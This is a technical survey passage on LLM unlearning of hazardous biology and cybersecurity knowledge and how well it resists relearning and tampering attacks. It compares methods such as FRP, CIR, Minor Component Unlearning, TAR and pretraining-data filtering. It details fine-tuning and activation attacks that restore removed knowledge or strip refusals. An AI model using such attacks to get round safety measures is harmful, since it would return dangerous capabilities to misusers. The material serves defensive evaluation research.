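One approach to resisting relearning is to move the weights far from where they started. In experiments on image classifiers, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) linked this distance to robustness in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They made the classifiers forget particular training images, which left accuracy on those images at about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images, then raised it to nearly 100%.

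A classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%, so the unlearned classifiers must still have held information about them.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predicted how well a model would resist. One is the distance $\lVert \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert_2$ between the unlearned weights and the original ones. The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the loss $L$ along the straight line between the two models. A common measure of it is the barrier

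$$B = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + t\,\theta\big) - (1-t)\,L(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}) - t\,L(\theta)\Big].$$

If $B$ is zero, the loss has no barrier along the line, so an attacker can follow it straight back. When the barrier is high, the attacker has to cross it or find a way around.

They used these findings to design a new class of unlearning methods with weight-space regularisation, and report better resistance to relearning than earlier methods achieved. A simple regulariser of this kind rewards distance directly:

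$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta) - \mu\, \lVert \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert_2,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the reward. If some direction leaves both losses unchanged, the optimiser can move along it for ever and keep lowering the total, so a developer would need to cap the distance.

Ordinary unlearning changes a language model's weights very little. In tests on TOFU with Llama 3.2 1B, NPO moved the weights an average distance of 0.75. An attacker who uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 moves them about 0.35 in the first step, so two or three steps in the right direction could undo the change. At a distance of 110, the same attacker would need more than 300 steps to get back to the original weights. But any weights that encode the knowledge would serve the attacker, and some may be much closer than the originals.

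### What distance leaves out

The TOFU distances come from *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), which argues that distance measures how far the weights moved but not which ones. A large random change can wreck a model or leave its knowledge intact, and a predictor based on distance would predict robustness in both cases.

To demonstrate this, they added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. MLP modules process each token separately within a layer, and many researchers believe they store most of a model's facts. The noise moved the weights a distance of 404, compared with 26 for RMU. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions barely changed, falling from 58.3% to 56.2%, and then to 53.5% after fine-tuning on retain data. The noisy model was far from the original and its accuracy did not recover, but only because it had forgotten almost nothing.

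The barrier was even less informative. It was zero for all 42 TOFU models they measured, which were made with gradient difference, NPO, RMU or their own pruning method. It may still be useful for image classifiers, where Siddiqui and colleagues tested it.

Across Ataee and Triantafillou's 11 attacked models, those with a larger change in the weights' sensitivity to the forgotten subject tended to recover more (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is partly because some models had barely been changed by unlearning and so had nothing to regain.

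### FRAG

Chen and colleagues propose a score that takes account of where the change is. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input channel $j$ of a layer to output $i$, let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of the channel's activation on forget and retain text. They define the weight's importance to each kind of text as

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon},$$

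where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $D$ for the squared change in each weight, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap is

$$\mathrm{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

The cosine is high when the largest changes fall on the most important weights. For example, if two weights of size 1 have activations of 4 and 1 on forget text, and 1 and 4 on retain text, then $F = (4, 0.25)$ and $R = (0.25, 4)$. FRAG is about 0.94 for an update that changes only the first weight, and zero for an update of any size that changes both equally.

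The score relies on the fact that, in a linear layer, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$. If a channel is inactive on retain text, fine-tuning on that text can't change its weights, so any forgetting stored there survives. The protection is weaker when the channel is slightly active, because Adam can scale up a small gradient. It is also weaker when the attacker has forget data, which activates the channel.

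Chen and colleagues tested FRAG against that harder attack, using both forget and retain data from TOFU. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the amount of recovery. A value of −1 would mean that higher scores always went with less recovery.

| Models included | Distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Both sizes (30 models) | −0.36 | −0.78 |
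| Both sizes, without their own pruning method (24 models) | −0.10 | −0.74 |

FRAG therefore predicts recovery much better than distance does, even among methods its designers didn't build. It also takes 25 seconds to compute on the smaller model, while the shortest attack takes about half an hour.

The correlation partly reflects a contrast between two kinds of method. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU change nearly every weight and have FRAG scores close to zero, while methods that delete selected weights score far higher and recover less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks methods of the first kind only coarsely. The correlation also depends on the importance measure. When they replaced activations with Fisher information, a measure based on squared gradients, the correlation on the smaller model changed from −0.92 to +0.57.

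### Forget-Retain Pruning

Their unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), applies the same principle by setting selected weights to zero. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by forget importance, retain importance and size, then combines the ranks:

$$S_{ij} = \mathrm{rank}(F_{ij}) - \beta\,\mathrm{rank}(R_{ij}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|).$$

FRP favours deleting large weights because deleting a weight near zero would change almost nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this preference. In its main setting, FRP deletes the top 3% of weights in each row of the MLP modules. It does not require gradient descent.

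The table shows averages over the three TOFU tasks for Llama 3.2 1B. Extraction strength (ES) is the largest fraction of an answer that a model can complete exactly when given the tokens before it, so a model that needs the first eight tokens of a ten-token answer scores 0.2. Selective Pruning is an earlier method that deletes whole neurons.

| Method | Utility | ES before attack | ES after retain data | ES after forget and retain data |
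|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| FRP, stronger setting | 0.384 | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| FRP, milder setting | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |

The stronger setting resisted relearning almost as well as the retrained model, but its utility was 36% lower. The milder setting had about the same utility as NPO, and relearning recovered much less of the forgotten knowledge than it did with NPO. In a separate comparison at equal utility, RMU's ES rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's.

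FRP's trade-off between utility and resistance to relearning looks worse on Llama 3.2 3B. NPO lost no utility, scoring 0.663 against 0.658 for the retrained model, while FRP's stronger setting fell to 0.499. After the attack with retain data alone, ES was 0.108 for NPO and 0.096 for FRP, a small gain for such a large loss of utility. FRP's advantage was larger when the attacker also had forget data, with an ES of 0.147 compared with 0.281 for NPO.

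FRP also reduced general performance when it was used to unlearn hazardous knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.8% on MMLU and from 58.3% to 42.9% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, which is less than half of the way to guessing. Fine-tuning on retain data did not raise the cybersecurity score. On Zephyr-7B, the same fine-tuning raised it from 34.4% to 37.6%, compared with 44.6% for the original model. Chen and colleagues do not report an attack using forget data on either model.

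Longer attacks on TOFU brought most of the answers back. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, FRP's ES rose to 0.120 after one epoch of training on forget and retain data, and to 0.752 after ten. A retrained model reached 0.365 in the same ten epochs, so about half of FRP's final score could be new learning. FRP also leaves exact zeros in the weights, so an attacker can see where the edit was. The attacker could then train only those weights at a high learning rate, which none of the reported attacks did.

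### Damage to neighbouring facts

FRP selects individual weights, but knowledge of a subject is usually spread across many weights that other capabilities also depend on. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning fails mainly because it damages these shared weights.

Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact itself or by damaging the model's representation of what "capital" means. Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates for different facts in Llama 3.2 1B. By their measure, unlearning the fact about Paris also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker who then trains the model on the capitals of other countries repairs its representation of "capital", which makes "Paris" likely again. This would explain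 why training on some forgotten facts restores others in RTT.

To test the explanation, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and attacked each result. They marked the point in each run where the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. The attacks generally reversed only the forgetting that came after this point. Sondej and Yang think Deeb and Roger found high recovery because they had tolerated a 5% loss of retained accuracy.

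Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it may not carry over to other models or retain sets. Disruption also cannot be the only factor, since FRP damages utility heavily and still resists relearning better than NPO.

### How CIR filters the update

Disruption masking, the filter in MUDMAN, blocks individual weights where forgetting conflicts with retention. Sondej and Yang found that some damage escapes this filter, because harmful changes come in whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. The reason is the form of the update. For a linear layer with input activation $\mathbf{a}$ and output gradient $\mathbf{g}$, gradient descent changes the weights by

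$$\Delta W = -\eta\, \mathbf{g}\,\mathbf{a}^\top.$$

A large entry in $\mathbf{a}$ affects an entire column, and a large entry in $\mathbf{g}$ affects an entire row. In an example with capital cities, masking whole rows and columns cut the ratio of damage to useful forgetting from 33% to 5%.

CIR goes further and filters directions, which can combine many entries. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A direction that is prominent across many texts probably carries something general. CIR removes the average activation $\mathbf{m}$ first and then the top $k$ components $\mathbf{v}_i$:

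$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - \frac{\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{m} \rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert^2}\,\mathbf{m}, \qquad \mathbf{a}_{\mathrm{pure}} = \mathbf{a}' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v}_i \rangle\, \mathbf{v}_i.$$

It filters the gradient in the same way and builds the weight update from the two filtered vectors. The model still runs on its full activations.

Suppose the activation for the sentence about France is $(10, 1, 0)$ and the one for Spain is $(10, 0, 1)$, where the first entry represents "a question about a capital". An ordinary update shifts the output for each input in proportion to its overlap with the French activation. That overlap is 101 for France and 100 for Spain, so the update damages both facts almost equally. Removing the first direction from the French activation leaves $(0, 1, 0)$, which has an overlap of 1 with France and 0 with Spain. The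 update now affects only the fact about France, but it is about 100 times weaker and needs a larger learning rate.

CIR removes 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and recomputes them after each pass over the forget set. Any number between 12 and 48 worked about equally well.

### MLP Breaking

CIR works with any forget loss, but the choice of loss affects how much the model forgets. When Sondej and Yang directly lowered the model's score for each forbidden answer, the model could no longer recall the answers but still recognised them in multiple-choice questions. Losses that act on the activations prevented both recall and recognition.

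Their preferred loss, MLP Breaking, compares the current output $\mathbf{h}$ of an MLP module with its original output $\mathbf{h}_o$ on forget text:

$$\ell_f = \frac{\max\big(0,\, \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}_o \rangle\big)}{\overline{\lVert \mathbf{h}_o \rVert}^{\,2}},$$

where the denominator is the square of the average length of the original outputs. The loss is about 1 before unlearning and reaches zero when the two outputs are at right angles. The retain loss penalises changes to the activations on retain text.

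Circuit Breakers, an earlier method, minimises the cosine of the angle between the original output $\mathbf{h}_o$ and the current output $\mathbf{h}$, which training can lower without removing any of the original output. If $\mathbf{h}_o = (3, 4)$, adding the perpendicular vector $(40, -30)$ reduces the cosine from 1 to 0.10 but leaves the original vector intact. The product $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{h}_o \rangle$ remains 25, so the addition does not lower MLP Breaking's loss.

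### CIR's results

Sondej and Yang unlearned WMDP questions in Llama-3.1-8B and attacked the model with 100 epochs of RTT. On cybersecurity, the CIR filter made a larger difference than the choice of loss. With the same small amount of damage allowed, adding CIR to Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy after the attack from 57.2% to 43.7%, and replacing the Circuit Breakers loss with MLP Breaking lowered it further to 37.4%.

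The CIR paper's main results are that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios exaggerate the difference because the baselines barely reduced accuracy. If one method lowers accuracy by half a point and another by 40 points, the ratio is 80, but it would drop to 40 if the first method happened to lower accuracy by a full point. The only baselines were gradient difference and Circuit Breakers, so the experiments don't show how CIR compares with SAM or TAR.

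The method takes only about two seconds per biosecurity fact on one GPU. But the main tests covered only 112 biosecurity and 165 cybersecurity questions, with three short sentences about each as the forget set. Sondej and Yang say that real protection would involve orders of magnitude more facts, and that existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless sentences. Writing better collections would require experts, and publishing them would be a security risk.

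Forgetting may also stay within one language. In an example about Paris, the ordinary update transferred to German at 54% of its strength, but to Russian at only 16% and to Portuguese at 4%. CIR is better suited to removing facts than tendencies such as deceptiveness, because it assumes that whatever is common across texts is harmless.

Xiao and colleagues later reran CIR on the same model and largely confirmed its benefit. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy after RTT by about 19 points on cybersecurity and 29 on biosecurity, while MMLU accuracy rose by three and six points. They used Sondej and Yang's filtered questions and much of their protocol, so any weakness in the shared set-up would affect both papers.

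### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues wanted to know why filtering out common directions helps. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget text, then followed the activations along each component through unlearning and relearning. Write $z_o$, $z_u$ and $z_r$ for an activation's position along component $k$ in the original, unlearned and attacked models. The share of the change that the attack reverses is

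$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{z_r - z_u}{z_o - z_u}.$$

If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 and the attack brings it back to 9, the ratio is $7/8$.

Gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, the few along which activations vary most. The attack often reversed more than 90% of those changes but a much smaller share of the changes to minor components. NPO, RMU, MLP Breaking and LoRA training showed the same pattern.

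### The two theorems

Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the original activations along component $k$. The first theorem says that the average squared change from unlearning is, apart from a small noise term, proportional to this variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_u - z_o)^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2.$$

The second gives the share of the change that $T$ steps of relearning reverse, with a constant $c$ that depends on the model and the learning rate:

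$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

This is the quadratic decay formula with variance in place of curvature. With $cT = 3$, a component of variance 1 recovers $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%, of the distance back to its original value, while a component of variance 0.01 recovers $1 - e^{-0.03}$, or only 3%. But an attacker who takes 100 times as many steps brings the minor component to 95% as well.

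To argue for lasting protection, Xiao and colleagues turn to noise in the attacker's gradient. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of the variance along component $k$ that texts on the same topic have in common. With $B$ examples in a batch, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{B\,\rho_k}{1 - \rho_k}}.$$

For a batch of 16, this is 12 when $\rho_k = 0.9$ and 0.13 when $\rho_k = 0.001$. Gradients from related texts point the same way along dominant components, so they add up, but they mostly cancel along minor components. This applies to RTT, where the attacker trains on different facts from the ones tested. It doesn't apply when the attacker has the forgotten text itself, because the gradient specific to that text is then the signal the attacker needs.

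Both theorems use a linearised model of training, which assumes that activations change in proportion to changes in the weights. This is reasonable only for small updates. The theorems also assume that a training step on one text shifts the activations of every text by the same vector. If this were exactly true, a model could not forget one fact and keep another. The second theorem also requires the attacker's data to have the same principal components as the forget set. For gradient ascent and NPO, the later layers must roughly preserve those components too.

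Xiao and colleagues say they use the simplification only to find how the effects scale with variance, and that moderate departures from it don't change the conclusions. The measured recovery ratios are better evidence than the proofs.

The same approach offers an explanation of CIR. Under a standard approximation, the curvature of the attacker's loss along a direction in a weight matrix is the variance of the activations multiplied by the variance of the gradients. If CIR removes directions where both variances are 100 and leaves only those where both are at most 1, the highest curvature falls from 10,000 to 1. The remaining changes then decay slowly during fine-tuning.

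### Minor Component Unlearning

Minor Component Unlearning builds this preference into the forget loss. (Its abbreviation, MCU, also stands for a different method, mode connectivity unlearning.) Before training, it computes the average activation and the top $K - 1$ principal components on forget text. During training it removes them from each activation:

$$P(\mathbf{h}) = \big(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{V}\mathbf{V}^\top\big)\,\mathbf{h},$$

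where the columns of $\mathbf{V}$ are the $K$ removed directions, each scaled to length 1. The loss then uses only what remains. For RMU and MLP Breaking, the new losses for one token are

$$\lVert P(\mathbf{h}) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\left(0,\; \frac{\langle P(\mathbf{h}),\, P(\mathbf{h}_o) \rangle}{\lVert P(\mathbf{h}_o) \rVert^2}\right).$$

In the RMU loss, $\mathbf{u}$ is RMU's random direction and $c$ its scaling coefficient.

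Suppose an MLP module's original output is $(10, 1)$, where the first entry is dominant and the second is specific to one fact. The plain MLP Breaking loss can reach zero by changing the output to $(-0.1, 1)$, which leaves the specific entry untouched. An attacker then only needs to restore the first entry. With the projection, the loss excludes the first entry, so it reaches zero only when the second entry does.

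CIR and Minor Component Unlearning can be used together, since CIR filters the weight update and Minor Component Unlearning changes the loss function. The table gives accuracy after RTT, first without and then with Minor Component Unlearning. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Base method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | *Years* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% → 53.9% | 49.8% → 48.7% | 64.3% → 54.9% |
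| MLP Breaking | 55.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 57.5% | 51.5% → 49.5% |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5% → 43.3% | 47.6% → 39.5% | 37.4% → 33.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% → 31.6% | 29.7% → 26.4% | 39.4% → 30.9% |

Accuracy fell in every pair, but on the two hazardous subjects the method did little on its own. Its gains there were larger when it was added to CIR, and MMLU accuracy was never more than 0.8 points lower. After an attack that restored biosecurity accuracy to 58.8% under MLP Breaking alone, the combination of the method, MLP Breaking and CIR was within two points of random guessing.

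It also reduced recovery in two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered accuracy on the hazardous subjects after the attack by 5 to 9 points.

### Checks on the explanation

The models in the main comparison had forgotten different amounts before the attack. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning and compared copies with nearly equal accuracy and similar loss on Wikipedia text.

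| Subject | Method | Before attack | After RTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | with Minor Component Unlearning | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biosecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biosecurity | with Minor Component Unlearning | 22.8% | 25.4% |

The advantage remained, so a difference in initial forgetting doesn't account for it.

They also tested whether removing other directions would help as much. On cybersecurity, removing the 32 most dominant directions gave 31.6% after the attack. Removing 32 directions from further down the list gave 36.9%, and removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR without any projection. The biosecurity results followed the same order but were closer together, at 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. This is the best evidence that the protection comes from avoiding the dominant directions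 in particular.

Xiao and colleagues chose the number of directions $K$ partly by looking at accuracy after the attack, which can favour a lucky setting. On cybersecurity, the result hardly depended on $K$, ranging from 31.3% to 33.3%. On biosecurity, every value they report from 4 to 32 beat CIR alone, but $K = 2$ did worse than CIR alone, at 36.7%. Leaving out the average direction also made the biosecurity result worse, at 35.4%.

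Another attack trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 35.8% on cybersecurity for MLP Breaking with CIR, but only to 28.7% for Minor Component Unlearning. On biosecurity, it rose to 31.8% and 28.0% respectively. An attacker who has the original model doesn't need to attack the unlearned one, so this test is useful mainly as a probe for hidden knowledge.

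One weakness of the attack as a probe is that it minimises squared differences between activations, which are largest along the dominant components that Minor Component Unlearning largely leaves alone. An attacker who gave more weight to low-variance components would target the forgetting more directly. The attack also recovered less than ordinary RTT on cybersecurity (28.7% compared with 31.6%), which suggests a better version is possible.

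No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments on Minor Component Unlearning, so the evidence for it comes from one group's tests on small sets of questions. A replication would be most informative if it included training on the tested facts, where the argument about cancelling gradients does not apply. Xiao and colleagues leave adversarial prompts and quantisation for later work.

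## How the formulations compare with each other and with retraining

Most results so far come from teams that tested their own methods against attacks they chose. A few studies test several methods against the same attacks, and others compare unlearned models with models that never learned the unwanted material. No study covers all the formulations.

### Eight methods under the same attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added the public TAR model, which gave them 65 models to attack. Five of their 11 kinds of attack changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by shifting its embeddings or activations, deleting 15% of its weights, or fine-tuning it in one of three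 ways.

The table shows each method's checkpoint with the best balance of forgetting and utility. Accuracy is on the WMDP biosecurity questions, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
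| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |

(ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, representation rerouting is another name for circuit breaking, and PB&J removes directions from the activations.)

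TAR resisted attack best. The most effective attack reversed about 20% of its forgetting, compared with 70% for RMU and more for every other method. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation (it scored 1.2 on MT-Bench), and Che and colleagues therefore call its robustness unremarkable. Their TAR runs simulated 16 attack steps in each of 200 rounds, about a fifteenth of the original total, so they may not show the method at its best.

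Adding LAT to RMU gave no benefit here. RMU + LAT gained 32 points under attack, and RMU alone gained 31. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, had found a modest advantage for LAT on a different model.

To choose the checkpoints, Che and colleagues used an unlearning score,

$$S = \frac{(A_0 - A) - (U_0 - U)}{A_0 - 0.25},$$

where $A_0$ and $A$ are the biosecurity accuracies before and after unlearning, and $U_0$ and $U$ are the utilities. MT-Bench makes up half of the utility figure. RMU lowered accuracy by 44 points and utility by 6, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.06)/0.45 = 0.84$. The score measures success on the standard objective, and it was a poor guide to robustness. Representation rerouting and ELM scored highest, at 0.96 and 0.95, yet attacks returned them to 66% and 71% accuracy.

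Recovery took very little training. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples, so the exact number of steps needed is uncertain. Their most telling result doesn't depend on that number, since a single step on 64 texts from the retain set, which leaves out the hazardous topics, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

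On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning also needed far less computation. One of the prompt attacks required at least 5,120 forward passes, while most of the fine-tuning attacks took at most a few dozen steps. An evaluator with time for only one kind of test would therefore learn most from fine-tuning.

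The comparison leaves out sharpness-aware unlearning, NPO, plateau methods such as BECON, methods that cap the retain loss, and filters that restrict which directions are used for forgetting. TAR and LAT are the only methods it includes that train against an explicit adversary.

### A tuned attacker against refusal

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a much more careful attacker. For each pair of model and attack, they automatically searched 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This limit excludes attacks that make a model sound harmful by badly damaging its general abilities. Without it, the search cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%.

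The tests measured refusal of harmful requests, not knowledge. They used StrongREJECT, a score that runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Each of the 21 models in the main test, including five with published defences, scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three eight-billion-parameter models. Four (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. The released TAR model did somewhat better, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 18%, compared with about 45% without the defence. About eight points of that gap came from answers in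 the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Some of these defences work against the weaker attackers they were designed for. When the attacker was limited to 64 steps and 2% of the data was harmful, a tuned version of Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of Booster and TAR in the same experiment left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

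These results apply only partly to unlearning. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model by design, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. A method that removed the knowledge could fail this test and still be useful. The results are stronger evidence against TAR and Booster, because both try to make fine-tuning fail regardless of what knowledge the model contains. *TamperBench* does not include sharpness-aware unlearning, filters on the unlearning gradient, or models trained on filtered data or by distillation.

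### Narrower comparisons

Other benchmarks cover more unlearning methods but fewer attackers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* measures how the ranking of RMU and NPO reverses with the type of fine-tuning. On its scale, where lower values mean less recovery, RMU scored between 0.32 and 0.36 after fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks, and NPO scored between 0.53 and 0.70. After relearning on forget data, RMU scored 0.79 and NPO 0.69. Any overall ranking of the two therefore depends on how the evaluator weights each kind of fine-tuning.

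*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) runs relearning attacks on models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU, NPO and KLUE on TOFU, with and without an extra training stage called UMU. UMU reduced how much forgotten knowledge the models recovered when trained on either forget data or ordinary instructions. In tests with RMU, it also made the models better at learning a new task. The new-task test is useful because a defence that blocks all learning would fail it. None of the four base methods simulates an attacker or flattens the loss.

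*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) is broader, with 14 methods on three sizes of Llama 3, but its main tables score the utility of existing methods with TOFU's official evaluator and that of its own method with a separate program, so the scores are not directly comparable. When the separate program is used for both, utility falls from 0.27 to 0.11. The paper says this fall is smaller than it appears in the main tables, but it is still a loss of about 60% of the remaining utility.

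### Filtering the pretraining data

All of these methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model. The alternative is to train a model that never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter has two stages:

1. Search each document for 6,178 technical terms, which Llama 3.3 70B extracted from research papers in the WMDP forget set. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data.
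2. Pass the remaining documents to a small classifier, which removes those that look hazardous.

About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the word search and did not go to the classifier. Applying both filtering stages throughout would add 0.83% to the training computation. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, a little over 8% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology.

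They also found that WMDP scores are a less reliable measure of knowledge than they look. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biosecurity questions, and three language models could all answer the same 405 questions correctly from the options alone. The strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on the full set, well above chance. Without those 405 questions, it scored 34.7%, compared with 43.2% for an unfiltered model. The filtered model's score fell to about chance when it had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Some of the remaining accuracy in other unlearned models may also come from test-taking shortcuts.

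The attack was among the largest in this field. It fine-tuned each model for two passes over the WMDP forget set (about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens), using either LoRA or all the weights. This took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted it better than models protected by circuit breaking, with or without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but restored no hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

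The filtered models provide the reference point that most unlearning studies lack. But O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate, and they didn't test sharpness-aware unlearning, so the factor of ten doesn't show how filtering compares with the most robust alternatives.

Filtering failed in other ways:

- The filtered models could use hazardous information in the prompt. They did well on questions about research papers when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.
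- Changes to the activations were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores, though not when the model judged each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught a general knack for multiple-choice tests.
- Adding false biology to the training data gave no clear further protection, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.
- Filtering doesn't seem to work for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any precise knowledge.

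O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering the training data with RMU in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It measured how much medical text, in tokens, an attacker needed to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens as against RMU when whole documents were removed. Keeping the documents but not training the model to predict the medical tokens raised this to three times, and removing those tokens raised it to 13 times. RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering as the models grew.

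The factor of 1.5 is far below the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*, although both concern the removal of documents. The two studies used different models, subjects and defences. One measured how long an attacker needs to catch up completely, and the other measured resistance over a fixed attack, so neither factor applies generally to comparisons between filtering and unlearning.

### Distilling an unlearned model

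Filtering takes little extra compute if a developer is about to train a model anyway, but applying it to an existing model means retraining from scratch. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for an intermediate approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

The researchers first tested what unlearning can achieve by changing behaviour alone. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English only. They then fine-tuned the first model until its output probabilities almost exactly matched the second's on both languages. Judged by its behaviour, the first model had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the first relearned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to match the English-only model's outputs relearned Korean only about as fast as the English-only model did. The results were similar for arithmetic,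 where the models had to forget multiplication and division.

Matching a retrained model's outputs is therefore not enough to resist relearning. The starting weights also matter, because fine-tuning changes them only as much as the new behaviour requires. This is a problem for every forget loss that acts only on outputs, including those of NPO and gradient ascent.

The remedy is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. With $\pi_T$ for the unlearned teacher and $\pi_\phi$ for the student, it solves

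$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. A student with random initial weights can learn a forgotten answer $Y$ only from the training text $X$ and the teacher's outputs $O$, so

$$I(\phi;\, Y) \le I\big((X, O);\, Y\big).$$

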